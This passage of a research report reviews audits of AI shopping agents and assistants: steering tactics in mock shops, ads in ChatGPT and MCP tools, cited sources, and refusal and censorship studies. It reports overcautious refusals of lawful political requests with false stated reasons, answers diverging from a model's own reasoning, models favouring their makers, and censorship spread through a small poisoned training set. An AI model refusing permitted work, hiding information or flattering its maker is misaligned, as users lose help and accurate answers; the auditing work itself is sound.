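Each request has exactly one right answer. It might ask for a laptop under $1,000 that is both the lightest and has the longest battery life, and only one laptop in the shop will fit. The researchers run every task on two versions of the site with the same products and final prices. One version is neutral. The other uses eight common commercial tactics:

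- sponsored products in prominent places
- search rankings that favour the shop's preferred products
- extra costs that appear late in the purchase ("drip pricing")
- discounts and reference prices that make an item look like a bargain
- add-ons or upgrades selected in advance
- claims about scarcity or popularity
- badges and reviews that make an item look trustworthy
- extra effort to inspect or correct a choice

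Across five families of models, agents bought the right product 79% of the time on the neutral sites and 17% on the steering ones. The best of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91% to 54%.

In the general store, the researchers also tested each tactic separately. Sponsored slots did the most damage, cutting Sol's success rate from 100% to 63%, followed by biased rankings (75%) and drip pricing (83%). Each of the other five tactics lowered it by 2 to 10 points. With all eight switched on, the rate was 52%. If the three strongest tactics had acted independently, those three alone would have cut it to about 40%, so the tactics probably made Sol fail on many of the same tasks. A law against biased rankings might therefore achieve little if shops could still sell the top slots.

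### How the agents go wrong

The agents' most common mistake was to stop looking too soon. In one test, the researchers moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. Afterward, they opened the page in all 60 trials and bought the product in 48. The new position did more than make the product visible, since agents had often looked at it before and rejected it.

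The problem was worst in a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the right product in 90% of trials on the neutral site and in none of 50 on the steering site, where it always stopped on page one and bought something that met the basic requirements. The neutral site's more helpful ranking may partly explain the 90% success rate, so that result doesn't prove that the agent could search a huge catalogue thoroughly by itself.

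Agents also assumed priorities that users had not stated. When a request asked for low weight and long battery life without ranking them, Sol usually bought the lightest laptop it had inspected if the user mentioned weight first, and the one with the longest battery life if the user mentioned battery life first. It explained that the user cared most about the first item. Someone who gives an agent two criteria should therefore say which matters more, or that they matter equally.

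Finally, some agents found the right product and then rejected it because they misread or forgot a fact. Most often they confused the listed price with the total. When drip pricing was the only tactic, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 trials. Each time, it chose the product whose full price appeared only on that product's page.

Newer models resist steering better. When the general store used all eight tactics and the models did little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the right product. GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With high reasoning effort, those rates rose to 48% and 90%. A provider that gives shopping tasks less reasoning to save computing power could therefore make its agent much easier to steer, and the user would probably notice only that it worked faster.

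The researchers also improved results by making agents write down the user's aims before browsing and check their decision before buying. In a set of tasks on the standard sites, this raised Terra's success rate from 12% to 67%. In the giant store, it raised Sol's from 0% to 80%. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4% with the same procedure and 23% after extra training. Providers with capable models could adopt such a procedure now, though their agents would shop more slowly.

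### How closely mock shops resemble real ones

ACES simplifies shopping: the agent can't scroll, open a product's page or read the text of reviews, and it has no information about the person it is buying for. A real agent may have a record that its user always buys the cheapest toothpaste, and the experiment with the price instruction suggests that this would change its choices considerably. The skincare and headphone tests are simpler still, since the model only reads a few descriptions and names a product.

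The sites in *CAVEAT* are much closer to real shopping, with search pages, carts and checkouts. But its steering sites never promote the right product, whereas real shops sometimes do, and few real shops use all eight tactics at full strength. The 17% success rate therefore comes from a stress test and does not estimate how often agents choose well on Amazon. The score also counts choosing the second-best laptop as a failure, even if the user would barely notice the difference.

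People might do badly in these shops too. Few would read 88 pages of results, and companies developed most of these tactics because they work on humans. Comparing an agent's choices on a neutral site and a steering site shows how much the steering changed those choices, but not whether the user would have chosen better alone. Wadi and Ma's comparison with human shoppers is more relevant to that question, and it found that the agents looked at more products and depended less on rank.

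In other ways, the mock shops may be too easy. Their tactics come from shops built for people and stay the same throughout the experiment. A real marketplace could show different pages to thousands of agents every day and keep whatever sold the most. Providers can improve their agents, but each update may change which position or badge works best, so marketplaces and providers would both have to keep testing.

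## Audits of advertising and sources in assistants now in use

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on some US users of the free plan and of Go, the cheapest subscription. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an ad for a grocery delivery service might follow a recipe, but OpenAI promised ads would not influence the answers. Outsiders can check part of that promise by opening accounts, asking questions and recording what appears on screen.

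### Ads below ChatGPT's answers

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first such audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, and held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text and usually promoted a company rather than a particular product.

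Poorer accounts received more ads. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an extra $50,000 would cut them by roughly 60%. In the flight tests, richer users got more sponsored recommendations, but the model selected what to promote in those tests, whereas an auction selects ChatGPT's ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a second-price auction, in which the next-highest bid sets the winner's price, with extra weight for ads that suit the conversation. The audit couldn't establish why ads varied with income. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the simulated accounts may have had slightly different conversations.

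How often ads appear depends heavily on what people ask. The audit found fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, but Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports ads below 26% of the answers to 50,006 US prompts with a commercial purpose. The marketing software company SE Ranking ran these prompts on 23 July. Evertune, another company that tracks brands in AI answers, found ads in about 13% of responses. The rate also changes quickly, and rose significantly within about two weeks in Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

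Every ad in SE Ranking's sample appeared below the answer. The answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.6% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.4%. This is some evidence against the crudest kind of steering, in which an advertiser pays to appear in the recommendation itself.

However, the figures lack a baseline. Companies that ChatGPT already recommends have less reason to advertise there, so even 3.6% could be more than those advertisers would have got without paying. Deda mentions that the same question can produce an ad in one session and none in the next, so a better test would be to ask each question many times and compare how often the answer names the advertiser with and without its ad. This test would still not detect bias if OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers in every conversation.

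If an American on the free plan asked about the hotel in Lyon, any ad they saw would probably send them to another intermediary. Booking.com accounted for 63% of the travel ads in the sample, although only 15% of travel prompts produced an ad. About one in seven ads was no closer to the user's question than a randomly chosen ad, which is probably too poor a match to steer anyone. For example, a clothing shop's ad appeared under a question about dating apps.

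The ads also seem to sell little. Shops earn $0.89 from each visit from a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 for a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). Most advertisers made no sales from the ChatGPT visits (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.*). This fits the bookshop experiment, in which putting sponsored books first had little effect and persuasive text had a large one. The ads may also sell little because people who ask a chatbot about a product are further from buying it than people who search for it on Google.

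Weak sales give OpenAI a reason to try more effective ad formats. Rijo calculates that advertisers would have to pay about $0.26 per click to get the same return as on Google, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. Prices that high can't last unless the ads improve. By October, OpenAI was testing more ads, including display ads (Bonifacic, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It had already changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, when it allowed some health and finance ads (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). An audit from last summer may therefore not describe the current product.

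The ChatGPT results do not automatically apply to other assistants. By January 2026, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus had shown or tried ads, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Copilot puts ads below the answer but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google can place ads within an AI Overview in some countries. Both formats put ads closer to the assistant's own advice than ChatGPT's separate box does.

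### Ads in the tools that agents call

An agent can also receive ads that its provider didn't sell. When it calls a tool through MCP, the server's reply may include sponsored products or links that earn the server's operator a commission. The user sees only the answer the model writes from this reply.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads in November. They contacted 332,130 MCP addresses, and 101,363 responded without requiring a login. The team read the servers' tool descriptions and sent test queries to tools that only look things up. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded. On 226 of these, ads appeared in the replies to the test queries.

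That percentage doesn't account for how often people's agents use each server, however, so a busy travel site counts as much as an abandoned hobby project. Many servers also have nothing to sell. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, so the researchers couldn't test them. Someone who uses an agent mainly for shopping might therefore encounter ads much more often than 0.57% of the time.

The ads themselves came with little explanation:

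| Information supplied with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
| --- | --- |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Why this ad was selected | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

In addition, 64.9% of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own site. An agent has to open such a link to find out where it leads.

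This is poor disclosure, but it isn't proof of steering. Most of the ads the team could classify were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a sale. A travel server could add an affiliate code to every hotel without changing the order of the results, and operators often use redirects just to count clicks. Only nine servers added items with a sponsorship marker. To detect steering, researchers would need to compare a server's rankings with the commissions it earns, which outsiders usually can't see.

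When researchers repeated a query exactly, they got almost the same ads, but when they added an intention to buy, the overlap fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pouryousef and colleagues interpret this as ads adapting to the user's intent. Ordinary search may also explain it, since a request to buy a tent should return different pages from a question about how tents work, and each page has its own affiliate link. The labels did not change, so people about to spend money got no clearer warning.

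Even a clear label may not reach the user, because the model can omit it from its answer, just as models in the flight tests often failed to mention a sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label that apps could display regardless of what the model writes, but they haven't measured how many existing labels reach users.

### The sites behind a shopping answer

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the websites that assistants consult before recommending anything. For an annex to its *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion on AI agents, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions between 20 and 30 May. Of these, 350 were "discovery" questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. The other 200 were follow-ups about the electronics and appliances, asking for priced offers from French retailers.

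ChatGPT reported both the sites it had consulted and those it cited in its answer. These are some of the sites it consulted most for the discovery questions:

| Site | Consulted | Cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 306 (87.4%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Wikipedia | 112 (32.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| TechRadar | 80 (22.9%) | 27 (7.7%) |
| Tom's Guide | 67 (19.1%) | 22 (6.3%) |
| SNCF Connect | 39 (11.1%) | 27 (7.7%) |
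| YouTube | 30 (8.6%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The authority gives Reddit's citation rate as 1.0%, apparently because it divided the two citations by the 200 follow-up questions instead of the 350 discovery questions. It also seems to have divided the 171 follow-up questions for which ChatGPT consulted Reddit by 350 instead of 200, which gives 48.9% rather than 85.5%. ChatGPT therefore consulted Reddit almost as often when the user wanted prices as it did for discovery questions.

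Readers couldn't tell from the citations that ChatGPT had looked at Reddit for nearly every answer. This matters because anyone can post on Reddit, including a seller posing as a happy customer. But ChatGPT may not have used what it found there. An archive of scientific papers also appeared among the sources for 30 of these shopping questions, and ChatGPT never cited it. The search tool probably returns many pages that the model doesn't use. Researchers could test Reddit's influence by running the same questions with Reddit blocked and checking which recommendations change.

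Gemini's interface listed the sites consulted but not those cited. YouTube came first on discovery questions, at 19.4%, just ahead of the French retailer Cdiscount at 18.9%. This could reflect self-preferencing, since Google owns YouTube and ChatGPT consulted it less than half as often. It could also reflect YouTube's huge number of product reviews, which would fit with its absence from Gemini's ten most consulted sites on questions about prices. A fair test would need an estimate of how often an assistant with no stake in YouTube should use it.

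The choice of assistant also affected which businesses could be found. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, and so used more English-language sources, which puts hotels with French-only websites at a disadvantage. But its hotel searches drew on many sites, with 152 cited for 50 questions, compared with 42 for 100 questions about transport.

The authority warns that the results have no statistical significance and are illustrations of how assistants behave, not formal findings. Still, chance can hardly explain the gap between 306 consultations and two citations. It is less clear whether the results apply to ordinary users, because the authority generated its questions with AI and sent them through the companies' programming interfaces instead of their apps. It noticed that Gemini's website seems to build in more of Google's own services than the interface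 does, so this method could miss self-preferencing.

### How Google's summaries affect clicks

The best causal evidence on a deployed product comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a field experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often places above its search results. In the experiment, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them and removed the overviews for 374, moving the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

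| Searches that would normally show an overview | With overview | Overview removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on unpaid links to other sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews cut visits to other sites by about 38% on searches where they appeared. Agarwal (2026) presented a later estimate of 39.8% in July. The two groups behaved alike on searches that wouldn't have shown an overview anyway, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so visits fell by around 15% across all searches, while the number of searches didn't change.

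Earlier evidence was weaker than the experiment because it compared different searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Any tendency by Google to show overviews for questions that need fewer clicks explains little of this difference. When the experiment removed overviews, searches that normally trigger one got nearly as many clicks as other searches.

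Position seems to matter too. The whole effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, and the first few links below it lost the most clicks. Overviews further down made no difference, although Google may put them there for different kinds of questions.

Google's layout diverts traffic from other sites, but it is harder to say whether it steers users against their interests. Many people probably stopped at the overview because it had answered their question, though people without overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily, so the overviews brought no measurable benefit. Clicks on ads didn't change detectably, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

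A third group had to use AI Mode for all their searches. Many left the study or installed other extensions to get around it, so the low click rates among those who stayed are only suggestive. The departures and workarounds show that some users will go to considerable trouble to avoid an assistant they didn't choose.

### What outsiders can't see without the provider's logs

Agarwal and Sen could remove an overview because it is a separate box on a web page, but outsiders can't remove a commercial instruction from ChatGPT or even find out whether there is one. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that without access to the training, users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

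Repeated tests from outside would help, but they can't separate the effect of payment from other causes. If an assistant starts recommending a hotel chain twice as often in the month after the chain signs a deal with the assistant's provider, the deal might be responsible, or the provider might have updated the model. In the ACES mock shop, a model update was enough to change which brands sold best.

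A provider could answer the question by switching off the commercial arrangement for a random group of users. Companies already run randomized experiments. Before The Washington Post launched an AI search feature, it randomly chose which readers saw an AI answer above the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of those readers, about 35 times as many as Agarwal and Sen recruited.

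The same method would make retailers' figures on their own shopping assistants more informative. Customers who use the assistant may spend more than those who don't because people open it when they already intend to buy. To measure steering, a retailer would have to offer the assistant to a random half of its customers and record what both groups bought, paid and returned.

OpenAI gives even advertisers only total views and clicks, which protects users' privacy but keeps a company from seeing what ChatGPT wrote above its ad. For the Lyon booking, the provider's logs could show whether the assistant found the cheaper hotel, at which stage the hotel dropped out and what instructions applied at the time. An outside tester can only repeat the request and see that the hotel never appears.

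## Audits and cases of suppressed information and options

Auditors need a different method for each form of suppression: refusal, omission and exclusion. Softening is when an assistant plays something down without leaving it out, and auditors can measure it in much the same way as omission.

| | What the user sees | How auditors measure it | Common mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that" | Put the same question to several models, or to one model in several languages | Counting a request for clarification as a refusal |
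| Omission or softening | An answer that looks complete | Compare it with a reference text or with what most other models mention | Missing whatever all the models leave out |
| Exclusion | An answer that looks complete | Repeat the request and compare the answers with a list of everything that qualifies | Treating repeated answers as independent |

### A clinic that never appears

Suppose a town has 20 equally good clinics, and an assistant names five whenever someone asks for one. If it picked at random each time, a given clinic would have a 25% chance of appearing in each answer. The chance of its being absent from 30 answers would be

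0.75<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.00018, or about 0.02%

If a clinic the tester chose beforehand is missing from all 30 answers, the tester can be fairly sure that the assistant isn't picking at random. If the assistant does pick at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 clinics is missing from all 30 answers is about 0.4% in one town, but roughly one in six across an audit of 50 such towns.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they rarely are. Thirty identical requests will probably go to the same search index and return many of the same pages. If the 30 answers contain only as much information as five independent ones, the probability rises to 24%, and the absence means very little. Testers can reduce this problem by rewording the request and sending it on different days and from different accounts.

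Even if the assistant consistently leaves out the clinic, that doesn't show intent. The clinic might have no website, or it might be listed on a platform that blocks the assistant. In the ACES mock shop, agents never bought some products, although nobody had told them to avoid any. The hardest part in practice is defending the assumption that the clinics are equally good, which a tester has to do before calling the result a bias.

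### Counting refusals and omissions

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call a refusal "hard censorship" and an omission "soft censorship", whether or not anyone intended it. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages.

They sorted refusals by form. An error message or a stock reply repeated word for word suggests a separate filter around the model, while individually worded refusals suggest that the model learned to refuse in training. Another model compared each reply with a Wikipedia summary, so that a description of the wrong person didn't count as a refusal. About 3.3% of replies were refusals by this measure. At least one was reasonable, because Gemini had pointed out that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an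 American astronaut.

Omissions are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of what a description of a politician should include. Noels and colleagues therefore compared each model with the others, and counted an omission when it left out an accusation of a particular crime that at least 80% of the others included. In one group of developed countries, 310 figures had at least one accusation that met this threshold, and GPT-4o left out at least one for 9% of them.

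This method penalises short answers and can't detect an omission that most models share. It also provides little evidence about China, because the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures. But it did detect omissions that counting refusals would miss, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out.

Models may soften their answers much more often than they refuse to give them. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models 40,800 times and found that they declined to discuss a restricted book in only 0.07% of cases. Instead, they added warnings and hedges, depending on the type of book and how the question was framed. A parent may want such a warning, but caveats can put people off, as they may have done in the bookshop experiment.

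Some models show their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can compare the two without using another model as a reference. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) made this comparison for DeepSeek's R1. The model rarely refused outright, but its final answers often differed in substance from its reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used the language of mobilisation. This is good evidence that the model had the information missing from its answers, but auditors can only use the method when the provider shows the reasoning.

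### Political censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

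Some models gave false answers instead of refusing to answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu treat such inaccuracies as a sign of censorship because false answers make the truth harder to find, but a weak model could make the same mistakes simply for lack of information.

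Pan and Xu also tested other explanations for the difference in refusals. All the models refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages, which suggests that censored training data isn't the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models aren't simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study released before China's rules on generative AI took effect. This fits the theory that regulation causes the refusals, though it is only one model, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved causation.

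R1's censorship usually took the form of propaganda. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models answered. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply that was positive about China, and in the other 2.7% it explicitly refused. It censored nearly all of the same prompts in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. An audit in a single language could therefore be misleading.

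The censorship was in the model itself, so it remained when people ran R1 on their own computers. But the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. Naseh and colleagues tested how easily censorship could spread through such training by adding 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples. A small model trained on this mixture censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on maths and science tests barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the change.

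In the most informative test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten recent models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
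| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't do so for Chinese cities. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to help people organise. Averaged over the three settings, they refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Three of the models classified criticism without mobilisation correctly 95% of the time when asked, so they didn't refuse it because they mistook it for a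 call to organise.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often dodged the request, for instance by recommending official channels. They did this in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) concerns a similar shift in models that interpret images.

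Ranking models by country is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics was 18 points, but a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance. The gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

### The same tests on Western models

The American models in that experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern for other repressive states. The Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models in March, eight of them American. It asked each for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticise the government, such as Chile and the UK, and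 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

The requests came from Australia, so Thai law didn't apply to the user. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 16% to 59%, and the rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0% to 30%. Grok 4 Fast never refused. The Board's figures for Google's and DeepSeek's models are less certain, because either the text or a table seems to have the two companies' labels swapped.

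The models' explanations were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once citing a rule that covered all political figures "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, but this doesn't show that Google told it to obey them.

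Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other free countries. Taiwan protects free speech, so obedience to local law may not explain the model's refusals. The model may have learned that anything involving Taiwan and China is sensitive, without distinguishing between their laws.

A government that controls what people publish at home could affect foreign assistants through their training data, without contacting their providers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of bias from Chinese censorship in every model it tested. A study in *Nature*, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, found Chinese state media in an open dataset that developers use to train models. Neither this study nor the other one Fortune discussed showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models.

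Western providers also restrict answers about politics in Western countries. In the study by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with its default safety filters refused to answer more often than most other models, and it refused most often when asked about people from the US and other developed countries. Google may want to avoid accusations of bias, but these refusals can also keep voters from getting information about candidates.

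### Whether models spare their makers

A provider also has a reputation to protect. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as whether a story was accurate and how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models rated how favourable the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

The analysis measured how much more favorably each company's models treated scandals about that company, after adjusting for each model's general leniency and each scandal's severity. On the five-point scale, this bias was about 0.6 points for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.1 for OpenAI. It found no clear effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Within each of the four companies that showed an effect, the newest model was the least biased.

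One story was about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 replied that no change was needed and praised xAI's transparency. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical. A user would not notice a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points in a single conversation.

The cause could be a deliberate choice by the company, a side effect of training (for example, on employees' own writing about their employer), or a goal the model developed by itself. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

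The result also depends on the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI, after showing them a post tagged with a company's name. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the tag was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly lowered its estimates when the tag was Google. A model might still excuse its maker's scandals even if it treats its maker's forecasts neutrally. In an earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to associate their own company and its chief executive with positive words.

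In February 2025, users found an instruction for xAI's chatbot Grok to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval and that xAI had reversed it.

The instruction excluded sources instead of telling Grok what to say, so Grok could have summarised the remaining sources accurately, with genuine citations, and still have misled the user. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could do this to every user with a single sentence. People found out quickly because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions. If they had seen only its answers, they would have had to notice that a category of criticism was missing, and xAI could have blamed the search results.

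### What governments demand

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to ensure that their models' output upholds "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. According to the research institute CEIAS, 611 services and 306 apps had been registered by November 2025.

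The regulator also checks compliance. Pan and Xu describe audits of how models answer politically sensitive questions, and a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies strengthened their filters. Companies risk punishment if they let a forbidden answer through, but the regulator has little reason to punish them for refusing too much. This might explain why the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused even criticism that did not try to organise people.

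In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing US federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that shouldn't distort their output. It didn't regulate what companies sold to the public, but a provider that wants federal contracts might choose to change its model for everyone rather than maintain two versions.

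A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would go further. According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the commission is concerned that companies secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert considers this premise speculative and thinks the real problem is the refusals that the Oversight Board found.

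The American demands are much weaker than China's, which ban specific political content and require approval before launch. A rule against hidden distortion could protect users from an instruction like Grok's. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and an official with that power could label inconvenient facts as ideology. Providers might then soften their answers on disputed subjects to avoid trouble, even without a formal order.

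Chatbots have so far shown little sign of following the government's politics. When Brookings gave seven of them political quizzes, only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington. But the quizzes measured the opinions the chatbots expressed, so they would have missed facts the chatbots left out.

Informal pressure is the hardest to detect because there is no law to read. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models, as Google already does for requests to remove search results. This would reveal requests made to a company, but not restrictions a model learned from its training data.

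### Telling a safety refusal from censorship

Some refusals protect people. An assistant shouldn't give a suicidal user a method or explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent. Providers differ widely even in how they handle harmful requests. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put the same request to four popular chatbots. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. Across the audit, about one in three attacks produced harmful content. Removing every restriction in the name of free information would do more damage than sometimes refusing too much.

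Outsiders can separate the two by comparing models. Naseh and colleagues call a restriction "global" if models from different companies share it and "local" if only the target model has it. When they checked an existing collection of prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something dangerous. Counting all of R1's refusals on those prompts as political censorship would therefore have greatly exaggerated the censorship.

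But comparing models can misclassify refusals in either direction. If only Claude refuses a dangerous request, the rule would classify its caution as local censorship. If every model has learned from the same censored data, a political restriction would look global and therefore legitimate. The American models' 22.9% refusal rate for lawful activities in China shows that this concern is realistic.

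Changing one detail of the request, such as the city, is a better test of whether a refusal is about safety. A bomb recipe is as dangerous in Ottawa as in Beijing, so a model that refuses for safety reasons should refuse in both cases. A protest flyer is a harder case because protesting is riskier in Bangkok than in London, and models often gave this as their reason for refusing. But a model could address that risk by writing the flyer and adding a warning, and a dissident probably understands the danger better than the model does.

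Safety is a poor reason to refuse to say who Liu Xiaobo was, because the answer gives nobody the means to hurt anyone. An audit that separates factual questions like this one from requests for practical help should therefore give clearer evidence of censorship than one that counts all refusals together.

When an assistant leaves out a clinic, a tester can check whether safety was the reason. The clinic may have lost its licence, which the tester could look up in a public register. If it is licensed, the tester could see whether the assistant still recommends clinics with more complaints or worse inspection results. If so, safety probably isn't the reason.

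## Outages, withdrawals and dependence on a few providers

An assistant can also fail visibly, by not answering. The harm depends on how many people use the same assistant and whether they have another way to get things done.

### How many people rely on the same few assistants

In May 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had more than 84% of the world market for assistants, according to data from the firm Sensor Tower cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. Nolan (2026) gives the individual shares as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude. If each provider's failures affect all of its own users and nobody else's, these shares imply that ρ, the correlation in the earlier formula, is about 0.3.

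The 84% is a share of monthly users. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in each case, which probably double-counts people who use two assistants. Sensor Tower (2026) also measured time spent in the apps, and the top three, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, accounted for nearly 90% of it in the first quarter of 2026. The market is concentrated on both measures, but DeepSeek replaces Claude in the top three when the measure is time spent.

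Both leaders have reported growth since then. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

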